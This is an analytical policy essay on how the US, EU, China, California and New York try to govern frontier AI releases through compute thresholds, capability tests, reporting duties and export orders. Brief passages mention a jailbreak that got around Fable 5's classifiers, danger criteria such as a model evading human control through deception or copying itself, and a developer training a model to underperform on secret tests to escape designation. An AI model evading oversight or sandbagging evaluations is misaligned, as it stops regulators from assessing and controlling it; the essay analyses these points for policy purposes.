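# Can national AI rules govern the release of frontier systems?

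## What it takes to govern the release of an AI model

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which thousands of specialised chips process text, images and computer code for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the model predicts the material well. A general-purpose model can then translate, write software or look for security flaws in other people's software without separate training for each task. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Since 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and China have each tried to gain some control over whether and on what terms developers release such models.

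Much of the worry in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concerns misuse, including deceptive content and help with offensive cyber operations. The paper also shows how hard "frontier" is to define. It uses the word almost interchangeably with "general-purpose" and adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition, under which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data and so can perform a variety of tasks. A model from 2022 fits that description as well as one from 2026. The phrase "at the time" separates the two, but it is hard to write into a law.

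Very few organisations can build a frontier model. Private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, according to figures cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Even a comparatively cheap model takes a great deal of hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours of training for its V3 model of December 2024, or roughly 318 years on a single chip. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted five major American frontier developers: Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The count is a little arbitrary, since it leaves out Meta, which also trains large models. In China the leading developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, formerly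 Zhipu AI. Independent assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite placed the best Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones in mid-2026.

Most other governments therefore have to deal with a product that foreign firms make, and they have little time. Prabhakar and colleagues report that the price of getting an answer of a given quality from a model fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024. An ability that only a handful of firms can sell this year may soon be cheap and common.

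### The forms of release

A developer can put a finished model to use in four ways, and they differ a good deal in how much control anyone keeps.

The first is internal deployment, where the developer's own staff use the model for their work, whether or not it is later released. Release means making a model available outside its developer, so internal deployment is not strictly a form of release. It still matters to a government because a model can do research or write code inside a company for months without anyone outside knowing it exists.

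Access for selected partners comes next. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the American developer released one underlying model under two names on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards (measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model), went only to a small group of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity work. Later that month, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and about 100 of them regained access, according to reports in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

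The other version, Fable 5, went to the general public over the internet, with the weights kept private. With this kind of release, users send requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company and never hold the model file. The operator can therefore put other programs between the user and the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the exchange and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A method of getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

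The last form is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026. With enough computing power, users can run the model on private machines, train it further and remove its safeguards without the developer seeing.

Three of these forms can be undone, in the sense that someone can switch off the model. Internal use stops when management or a government orders it to stop. Partner access and public access over the internet stop when the operator closes the connection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received a government order on 12 June 2026 and shut off both of its new models for every customer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with an additional classifier in front of the same model. By the company's own measurement, the new classifier blocked the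 technique that had prompted the order in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. A developer that keeps the weights can therefore change the terms of a release later, as well as end it.

Switching a model off still does not take back answers that users have already received, and three days had passed between the launch and the order. An open-weight release allows much less control. The developer can delete the file from its own website, but it cannot delete other people's copies or add a new classifier to a model running on someone else's computer. Publishing weights is for practical purposes irreversible, so a government that wants to influence the decision has to act before the release.

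### What a government has to be able to do

To govern the release of an AI model, a government must be able to do six things: learn that the model exists before its release, test it, attach conditions to its release, block the release if those conditions are not enough, withdraw the model if problems appear later, and do all of this to foreign firms as well as domestic ones. Some of these abilities depend on others, since a government can't test a model it doesn't know about, but most governments have some and lack the rest.

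A government can't easily tell from outside that a model is being trained, because a training run looks like any other work in a data centre. It learns of a model either because the law requires the developer to report it or because the developer chooses to. The US order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on developers to come forward voluntarily. It directs officials to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides with the help of a classified test of cyber capabilities.

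Testing requires access to the model, people and machines. Two public bodies do most of this work for their governments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, which founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its American counterpart tests models for the Commerce Department from within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in October 2026 it took its present name, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name fits a presidential directive that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super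 Intelligence'* (2026). Most documents from the period call the body CAISI.

Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, but had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the bills to give it one. A more basic difficulty is that a test shows only how a model behaves in one particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on how the user prompts it and which tools it can operate, and that methods for foreseeing misuse remain immature. Anthropic says its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Within days of release, the government still received a report by Amazon researchers describing a way around them. It is unclear how serious that finding was,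 since Anthropic maintains that several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

A government can attach conditions to a model's release instead of simply allowing or blocking it, and much of the actual bargaining is over those conditions. It might require particular safeguards, limit who may use the model, or insist that the developer keep records. Anthropic's own policy, for instance, is to retain Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and a regulator could require the same. Limits on who may use a model are more contentious. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking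 the customers".

The European Union sets its conditions by statute, in the AI Act. Most duties under the Act apply once a model is "placed on the market", which means first made available in the Union, whether for money or free of charge. A model that its developer keeps in-house ordinarily does not trigger them. Providers have extra duties for models that present "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models.

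A government can refuse a release only if it has an approval regime, a rule under which a model may not be released until a public authority has agreed or a set period for objection has passed. The usual argument for such a rule is that checks after release come too late to prevent irreversible harm. At least one firm that would be subject to some power of refusal supports it. Anthropic wrote, in the same statement that protested against the June order, that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

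Withdrawing a model requires a legal power and a way to target it. The American order of 12 June barred foreign nationals anywhere from accessing the two Anthropic models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so it restricted internal use as well as release. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access. The order was an is-informed letter, by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence, effective at once and without public rulemaking. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter. Just Security, a law and policy journal, observed that officials had used such letters before for exports to particular parties that might be involved in weapons programmes, but never this broadly.

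A government can reach foreign firms by making access to its market depend on its rules, as the EU does, and this works on any company that wants European customers. US export controls bind American developers and, through them, their foreign users, but give Washington no control over a model that a foreign company trains. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the US government had ordered the restrictions on Anthropic's models. CAISI could assess the Chinese model after its release, and NIST lists the evaluation of adversaries' systems among the centre's tasks, but an evaluation does not delay downloads.

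### The instruments, 2023 to 2026

A binding instrument is not always more useful than a voluntary one. Prabhakar and colleagues note that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a binding law, even though firms face no penalty for ignoring it. They also note that a statute can create a duty but leave later rules to set out how it works. The table therefore lists each instrument's legal force separately from the abilities it supplies.

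| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Abilities supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules for generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Know, test, condition, refuse and withdraw, for services to the public in China |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Binding; revoked January 2025 | Know |
| Bletchley summit (UK) | November 2023 | Political declaration | Test, where firms agree |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; general-purpose model duties from August 2025 | Binding | Know, test, condition, withdraw; reach foreign firms that supply the EU |
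| Japan's AI Promotion Act | 2025 | Statute without penalties for firms | Know, by requesting information |
| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Know and test, where firms agree |
| US export directive to Anthropic | 12 June 2026; lifted 30 June | Binding on one company | Withdraw |

Some of the rules in the table are more fragile than they appear there. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy, lists the 2023 American *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. The next president revoked it fifteen months after it was signed. A statute such as the EU's is harder to undo, but it depends on technical standards and on staff who can enforce it. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against treating a written commitment as proof of compliance.

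Governments outside China have mostly declined to put in writing a power to refuse a model's release. The EU Act requires no prior consent to a release, and the June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". US practice has since moved away from that position. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted by CNA. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the result as a licensing system in fact if not in law. The order had given officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. As of 13 October, the administration had not published it, and the public could not tell which models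 it covered.

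## Deciding which models the rules cover

A release rule has to specify which models it covers before anyone knows much about them. Lawmakers have based coverage on the amount of computation used in training, the capabilities a model shows in tests, and the size of the company behind it. Several recent laws combine two of these criteria. All three are proxies for how much harm a model could do once people can use it, which nobody can measure directly.

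### Training compute

A rule with a compute threshold covers any model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The numbers are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros).

The American executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) began with a definition based on danger. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,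 automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

No official could apply that definition to a model still in training. The order therefore based its reporting duties on computing thresholds until the Commerce Department could write better criteria. The duties covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because even a small, cheap specialised model can be useful for work on pathogens. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would need about twelve days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice.

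The European threshold is ten times lower. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to accept its arguments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should weigh, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach in the European market. The Act presumes that a model has high reach if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

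South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the figure to a decree, which puts it at 10^26 FLOP.

Anyone who knows two facts about a model can work out roughly where it stands, with a standard approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

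6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European line and a little over a third of the American one. European law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while the 2023 order's reporting rule would not have covered it. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is above both lines. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of training runs, estimates it at about 5 × 10^26. xAI has not published the two numbers that the formula needs. Most leading developers now keep them private too, so outsiders have to estimate from the chips used and the training time.

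The same reasoning lets a regulator check what a developer declares. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Spread over the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported, that is about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is a believable speed for the hardware, so the compute estimate and the reported chip-hours are consistent.

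### Where the count misleads

This is awkward for the threshold because V3 was the base for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues cite R1 to show that post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, can produce strong reasoning. The main technique was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek later said this stage cost $294,000, about a twentieth of what it had reported for V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed nearly as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. Its total computation was still well below 10^25.

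Flagship models can also rank differently by training compute than by capability, for at least one generation. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 was an enormous text-prediction run. For GPT-5, on Epoch's account, OpenAI took a smaller base model and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which at that point improved capability more per operation. A rule with its compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. Epoch did not expect this to last, since developers would scale up reinforcement learning until it too needed a lot of compute, and it predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute again.

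Lawmakers accounted for post-training. The AI Act's preamble counts computation across pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and California's 2025 frontier law counts reinforcement learning as well. But a FLOP used in one stage does not add the same ability as a FLOP used in another, so the total is a less reliable measure of a model's ability than it used to be.

Training-compute thresholds do not count the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. Ansari points out that both the EU threshold and the 2023 American one leave this out, and suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a system that makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured,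 but the direction is right. This is also difficult for a pre-release rule to address because customers, as well as the developer, choose how much computation to use on an answer, and they can use more after the model is released.

Distillation can also keep a capable model below the computation threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the computation. The European count may include the computation used to generate those outputs, but the preamble does not mention the large model's original training, which used most of the computation. The New York legislature tried to close this gap in the bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

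As algorithms improve, even developers who aren't trying to avoid a fixed compute threshold will fall below it with models as capable as those it once covered. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over two years.

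### Compute as a first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that small models often outperform larger ones, and that governments had chosen their thresholds with little evidence. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler conceded much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) but still defended the thresholds. They argued that regulators should use compute to identify which models deserve a closer look, but should not rely on it alone to decide what the developer must then do. The great advantage of compute for this purpose is that developers can estimate it before training, since they have to reserve the chips in advance, whereas a capability test has to wait until there is a model to test.

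The reply to Hooker relies on a second stage to correct the errors of the first. This works well when the filter catches a large but harmless model, because a regulator can examine it and let it go. It doesn't help when the filter misses a dangerous model, because nobody examines it. R1 and distilled models are missed in this way, so the reply is convincing only if the threshold is low or officials have another way to bring a model under the rules. The EU has both, while the 2023 order set a high threshold and invited the Commerce Department to revise it.

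Work since 2024 has mostly refined this position. According to Ansari, Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways around a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of computation when the model is run. Erben and colleagues have proposed a method for measuring and updating the EU's cumulative count, though Ansari notes that it covers only training. Ansari concludes that a threshold is still useful for screening models at the training stage but cannot govern what happens afterwards.

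A low threshold catches more models every year, and a testing body that can examine a dozen models a year thoroughly can't do the same for a hundred. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

They also considered a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. That would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. It suits a regulator that wants to look at whatever is new, but not one worried about a particular ability, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as able to do so after a competitor trains one ten times larger.

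### The size of the developer

Compute thresholds don't measure whether a developer can afford to comply, and American state lawmakers have worried about the burden on start-ups and universities. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only if the training also cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones.

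SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26-operation threshold for frontier models but applied its financial test to the company instead of the model. Its heavier duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York's 2025 RAISE Act bill originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, but later amendments replaced this with California's revenue test.

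| Instrument | Where the line falls | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation by the Commission | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, by decree | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | In force |
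| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | Voluntary |

Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue test spares small firms. But it would miss a company like Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist and raised billions of dollars from investors before it had any product. The test would cover such a company only after its first commercial success, which is too late for a rule meant to work before release.

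A trigger based on a company's research spending avoids this problem. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed one in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and gave a billion dollars a year as one possible figure. They would regulate the company as a whole rather than each model, partly because some risks arise inside a laboratory before it has settled on a model to release. Officials would also not have to argue over whether a distilled version or a minor update counts as a new model. But the rule would miss a cheap, capable model from a company that spends little on research, so it handles R1 no better than a compute threshold does.

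### A secret test of capability

Measuring capability directly should work better than both proxies, and the US government chose this approach in June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" based only on its "advanced cyber capabilities", and not on the other two dangers in the 2023 definition, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define the term, and warns of gaps in coverage if officials draw the criteria narrowly.

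David Sacks, a former White House adviser, expected the rules to be narrow. He wrote that they would apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to incremental versions of existing models, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The framework that officials showed to companies in August seems to use a different test. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, with no clear definition of "state of the art". A model that is the best in the world by a small margin could easily be state of the art without being a step-change. A month later, one source summed up the government's definition for industry as "you know what I mean", according to a further Axios *Scoop* (2026).

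The framework's oddest feature is that it covers only closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release, and quotes a policy adviser who said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Excluding foreign developers is reasonable, since they would be unlikely to volunteer. But the framework also excludes American open-weight models, for which review before release matters most because nobody can undo the release.

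Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. One reasonable argument for hiding the test questions is that a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on exactly those tasks and escape designation. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, also accepts that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect.

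Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. Hickok expects that participating companies will learn their models' scores. If so, a company that submits several models, and learns which of them the government designates, can soon estimate the threshold roughly. Secrecy would then no longer stop the firms best placed to game the test. Smaller AI companies, researchers and journalists, according to Hickok, still cannot find out what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Even a participating company's engineers who lack a security clearance may not know. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

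The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no one outside the agencies checks the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody else can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, assess the standard independently. The tests could stay classified under this plan.

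A proposal in Tech Policy Press would keep the detailed tests secret but publish a compute or capability screen, updated over time, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This would bring back the crude first filter, followed by a secret test. It is probably the best way to use both. Developers could plan around the public threshold, but anyone training a model to pass the test would still have to guess the questions. Officials would also need the power to call in models that fall below the screen, as the European Commission can, or the next R1 would never reach the secret test.

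## Finding out about a model before it is released

Officials can call in a model for review only if they know it exists. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the most ambitious American attempt to make developers report their models, but President Trump revoked it before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made reporting routine. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws, but the duties these laws impose mostly begin later in a model's life.

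### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to develop them. Because intent was enough, companies could be required to report before they began training.

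Companies had to report any training under way or planned, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model's weights, and what they did to prevent theft of the weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and explain what they had done about the problems found. NIST was supposed to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. This interim duty covered only tests a company had chosen to run, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no results to send.

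Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. This would have given officials a rough way to check the developers' reports, because they could have questioned a company that had an enormous cluster but had declared no training run. Another part of the section, based on emergency economic powers, told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks.

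Section 4.2 required disclosure but gave no official the power to refuse a release. A company could have reported that its model gave novices real help with a biological weapon, released the model the next day, and still complied with the section. Officials could have tried persuasion or looked for a legal power outside the order.

### The rule that Commerce never finished

Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that runs export controls, would have operated it.

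Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it had a training run or cluster above the thresholds, or planned one within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions would have to cover the subjects listed in the order but "may not be limited to" them, so officials could ask about a new danger without writing a new rule. After a company's last reportable activity, it would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to add.

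A notice due on 15 April would have listed everything planned up to 15 October. But a company that decided on 20 April to start training in May would not have had to mention it until 15 July, and the detailed answers might not have arrived until late August. That is probably early enough for a flagship model that takes many months to train and test, but it might be too late for a successor developed quickly.

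The burden was small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that answering would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, argued that the rule mattered because it would let the government choose what to ask. Developers already shared some safety information voluntarily, but they decided what to send and when. The rule would have carried civil and criminal penalties, and reading the answers would have taught officials which questions to ask. Bullock expected some version of it to take effect unless the next administration scrapped it. Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence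 Models* (2024) closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and Commerce never issued a final version.

### Whether the Defense Production Act was stretched

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Republicans objected almost at once. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent and concerning, as reported in Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She pointed out that he had not used the same powers to speed up environmental permits for chip factories.

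*White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the record of a House Oversight Committee hearing in March 2024, sets out the legal objection more fully. Twenty state attorneys general had written to the Commerce Department that the Defense Production Act lets the government promote production but not act as a gatekeeper for new technology. Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, added that the Act provides powers for wars and emergencies, which end, whereas AI is here to stay and the new reporting powers had no natural end date.

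The gatekeeping charge is hard to reconcile with section 4.2, which did not require developers to get approval before a release. The text of the Act also favours the government on collecting information. Section 705 lets the president require whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and critical infrastructure. Bullock concedes that a permanent reporting system was new, since officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994. But he found nothing in the Act that prohibits a permanent system.

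A lawsuit would probably have had to come from one of the companies covered, and none of the leading developers seemed interested. In its comments on the rule, Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times. OpenAI wanted the bureau to stick to standardised questions relevant to national security. Neither objected to mandatory reporting itself.

The bureau's own justification was more strained. It argued that military suppliers would need frontier models, so the government had to know whether to encourage their development and whether they were reliable enough for military equipment. This argument only indirectly supports asking whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen. The bureau also argued that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who used such models, which is closer to what worried most supporters of the order.

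The Act could probably support a duty to report, but not much more. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) considers whether the Trump administration could use it to force developers to submit models for vetting, and concludes that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any of the Act's powers. Section 705 is in a part of the Act that the paper describes as a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the rest. The Act's powers to impose contracts and control the distribution of goods seem more promising, but LawAI, a legal research group, considers them largely untested. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* says that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation".

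At the hearing, Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports would give a foreign adversary a target list. This practical objection deserves more attention than it got. The bureau's files would have held the locations of the largest clusters, the measures protecting each model's weights, and the dangerous abilities that red teams had found. The Act makes such submissions confidential, but that would not stop a foreign adversary from stealing them.

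### What the revocation shows

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted four days later that he had also signalled a review of all Biden-era AI guidance. The proposed reporting rule had not been finalised and no longer had political support.

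The reporting duty ended because a new president disagreed with the old one. No court had ruled against it, and the companies had not refused to comply. Commerce had taken more than ten months after the order to propose a rule. A final rule would have been harder to undo, because an agency normally has to consult the public before withdrawing one, but officials who disliked it could still have stopped sending questions. An executive order lets the government start collecting information quickly, but the next administration can end the collection just as quickly.

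### The state laws

State legislatures have since passed laws that a new president cannot revoke. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and imposes many nearly identical duties. Illinois has followed with SB 315. The federal government could still override these laws. A Trump order described in The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

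In California and New York the main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the state | No | Yes, before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York; renewed every two years |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, with a yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Same |
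| Publish a report on a new model | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, in confidence | Every three months, in confidence |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No |
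| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The safety framework explains how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The report on a new model covers its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A company may publish this report on the day of release, so California's officials might learn about a model only when its customers do.

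California lets a developer replace the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries with another reasonable schedule if it tells the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing. In either state, the developer writes the summary of its assessments itself and doesn't have to attach the evaluation data. Neither law sets up an independent way to check the summary.

The maximum penalties are also low for firms of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A fine like that might still embarrass a firm that published a false statement, which may deter it more than the money. But the fine wouldn't make much difference to a firm with a serious commercial reason to keep a model secret.

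### When the duty to report should begin

A duty to report a model at release is the easiest to enforce, because a release is public, but it is the least useful to a government that wants to act beforehand. A duty that begins with training gives officials months of warning, but nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. If the duty begins with internal use, which comes between the two, the developer has a working model and some idea of its abilities, and the model may already be doing important work.

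A company's internal use of a model can be riskier than anything its customers are allowed to do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software or start training runs. OpenAI had aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026. That month, it reported in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had done so. The system completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

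Kwon and Casper examined the EU AI Act with its code of practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found that under all four it is unclear when internal use counts, it is hard to keep up with models that change constantly, and regulators depend on the company to tell them what exists.

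The uncertainty comes partly from how the rules are written. California and New York both require a developer to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a frontier model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A company could count users, hours, or how much it relies on the model's work, and reach different answers. The federal bill would prohibit the deployment of models that don't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company that never released its model would not break the prohibition. In the EU, whether the rules cover purely internal models depends on how one reads several provisions together, and the detailed report on a model is due only when the provider places it on the market.

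Kwon and Casper give an example of the difficulty with changing models. A company assesses a model in January. In February it trains the model a little further each day, connects it to new tools and gives it new jobs. By March the model may be far more capable, yet no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure, because the company itself decides what counts as a substantial modification. The next quarterly summary should mention the difference, but not in detail.

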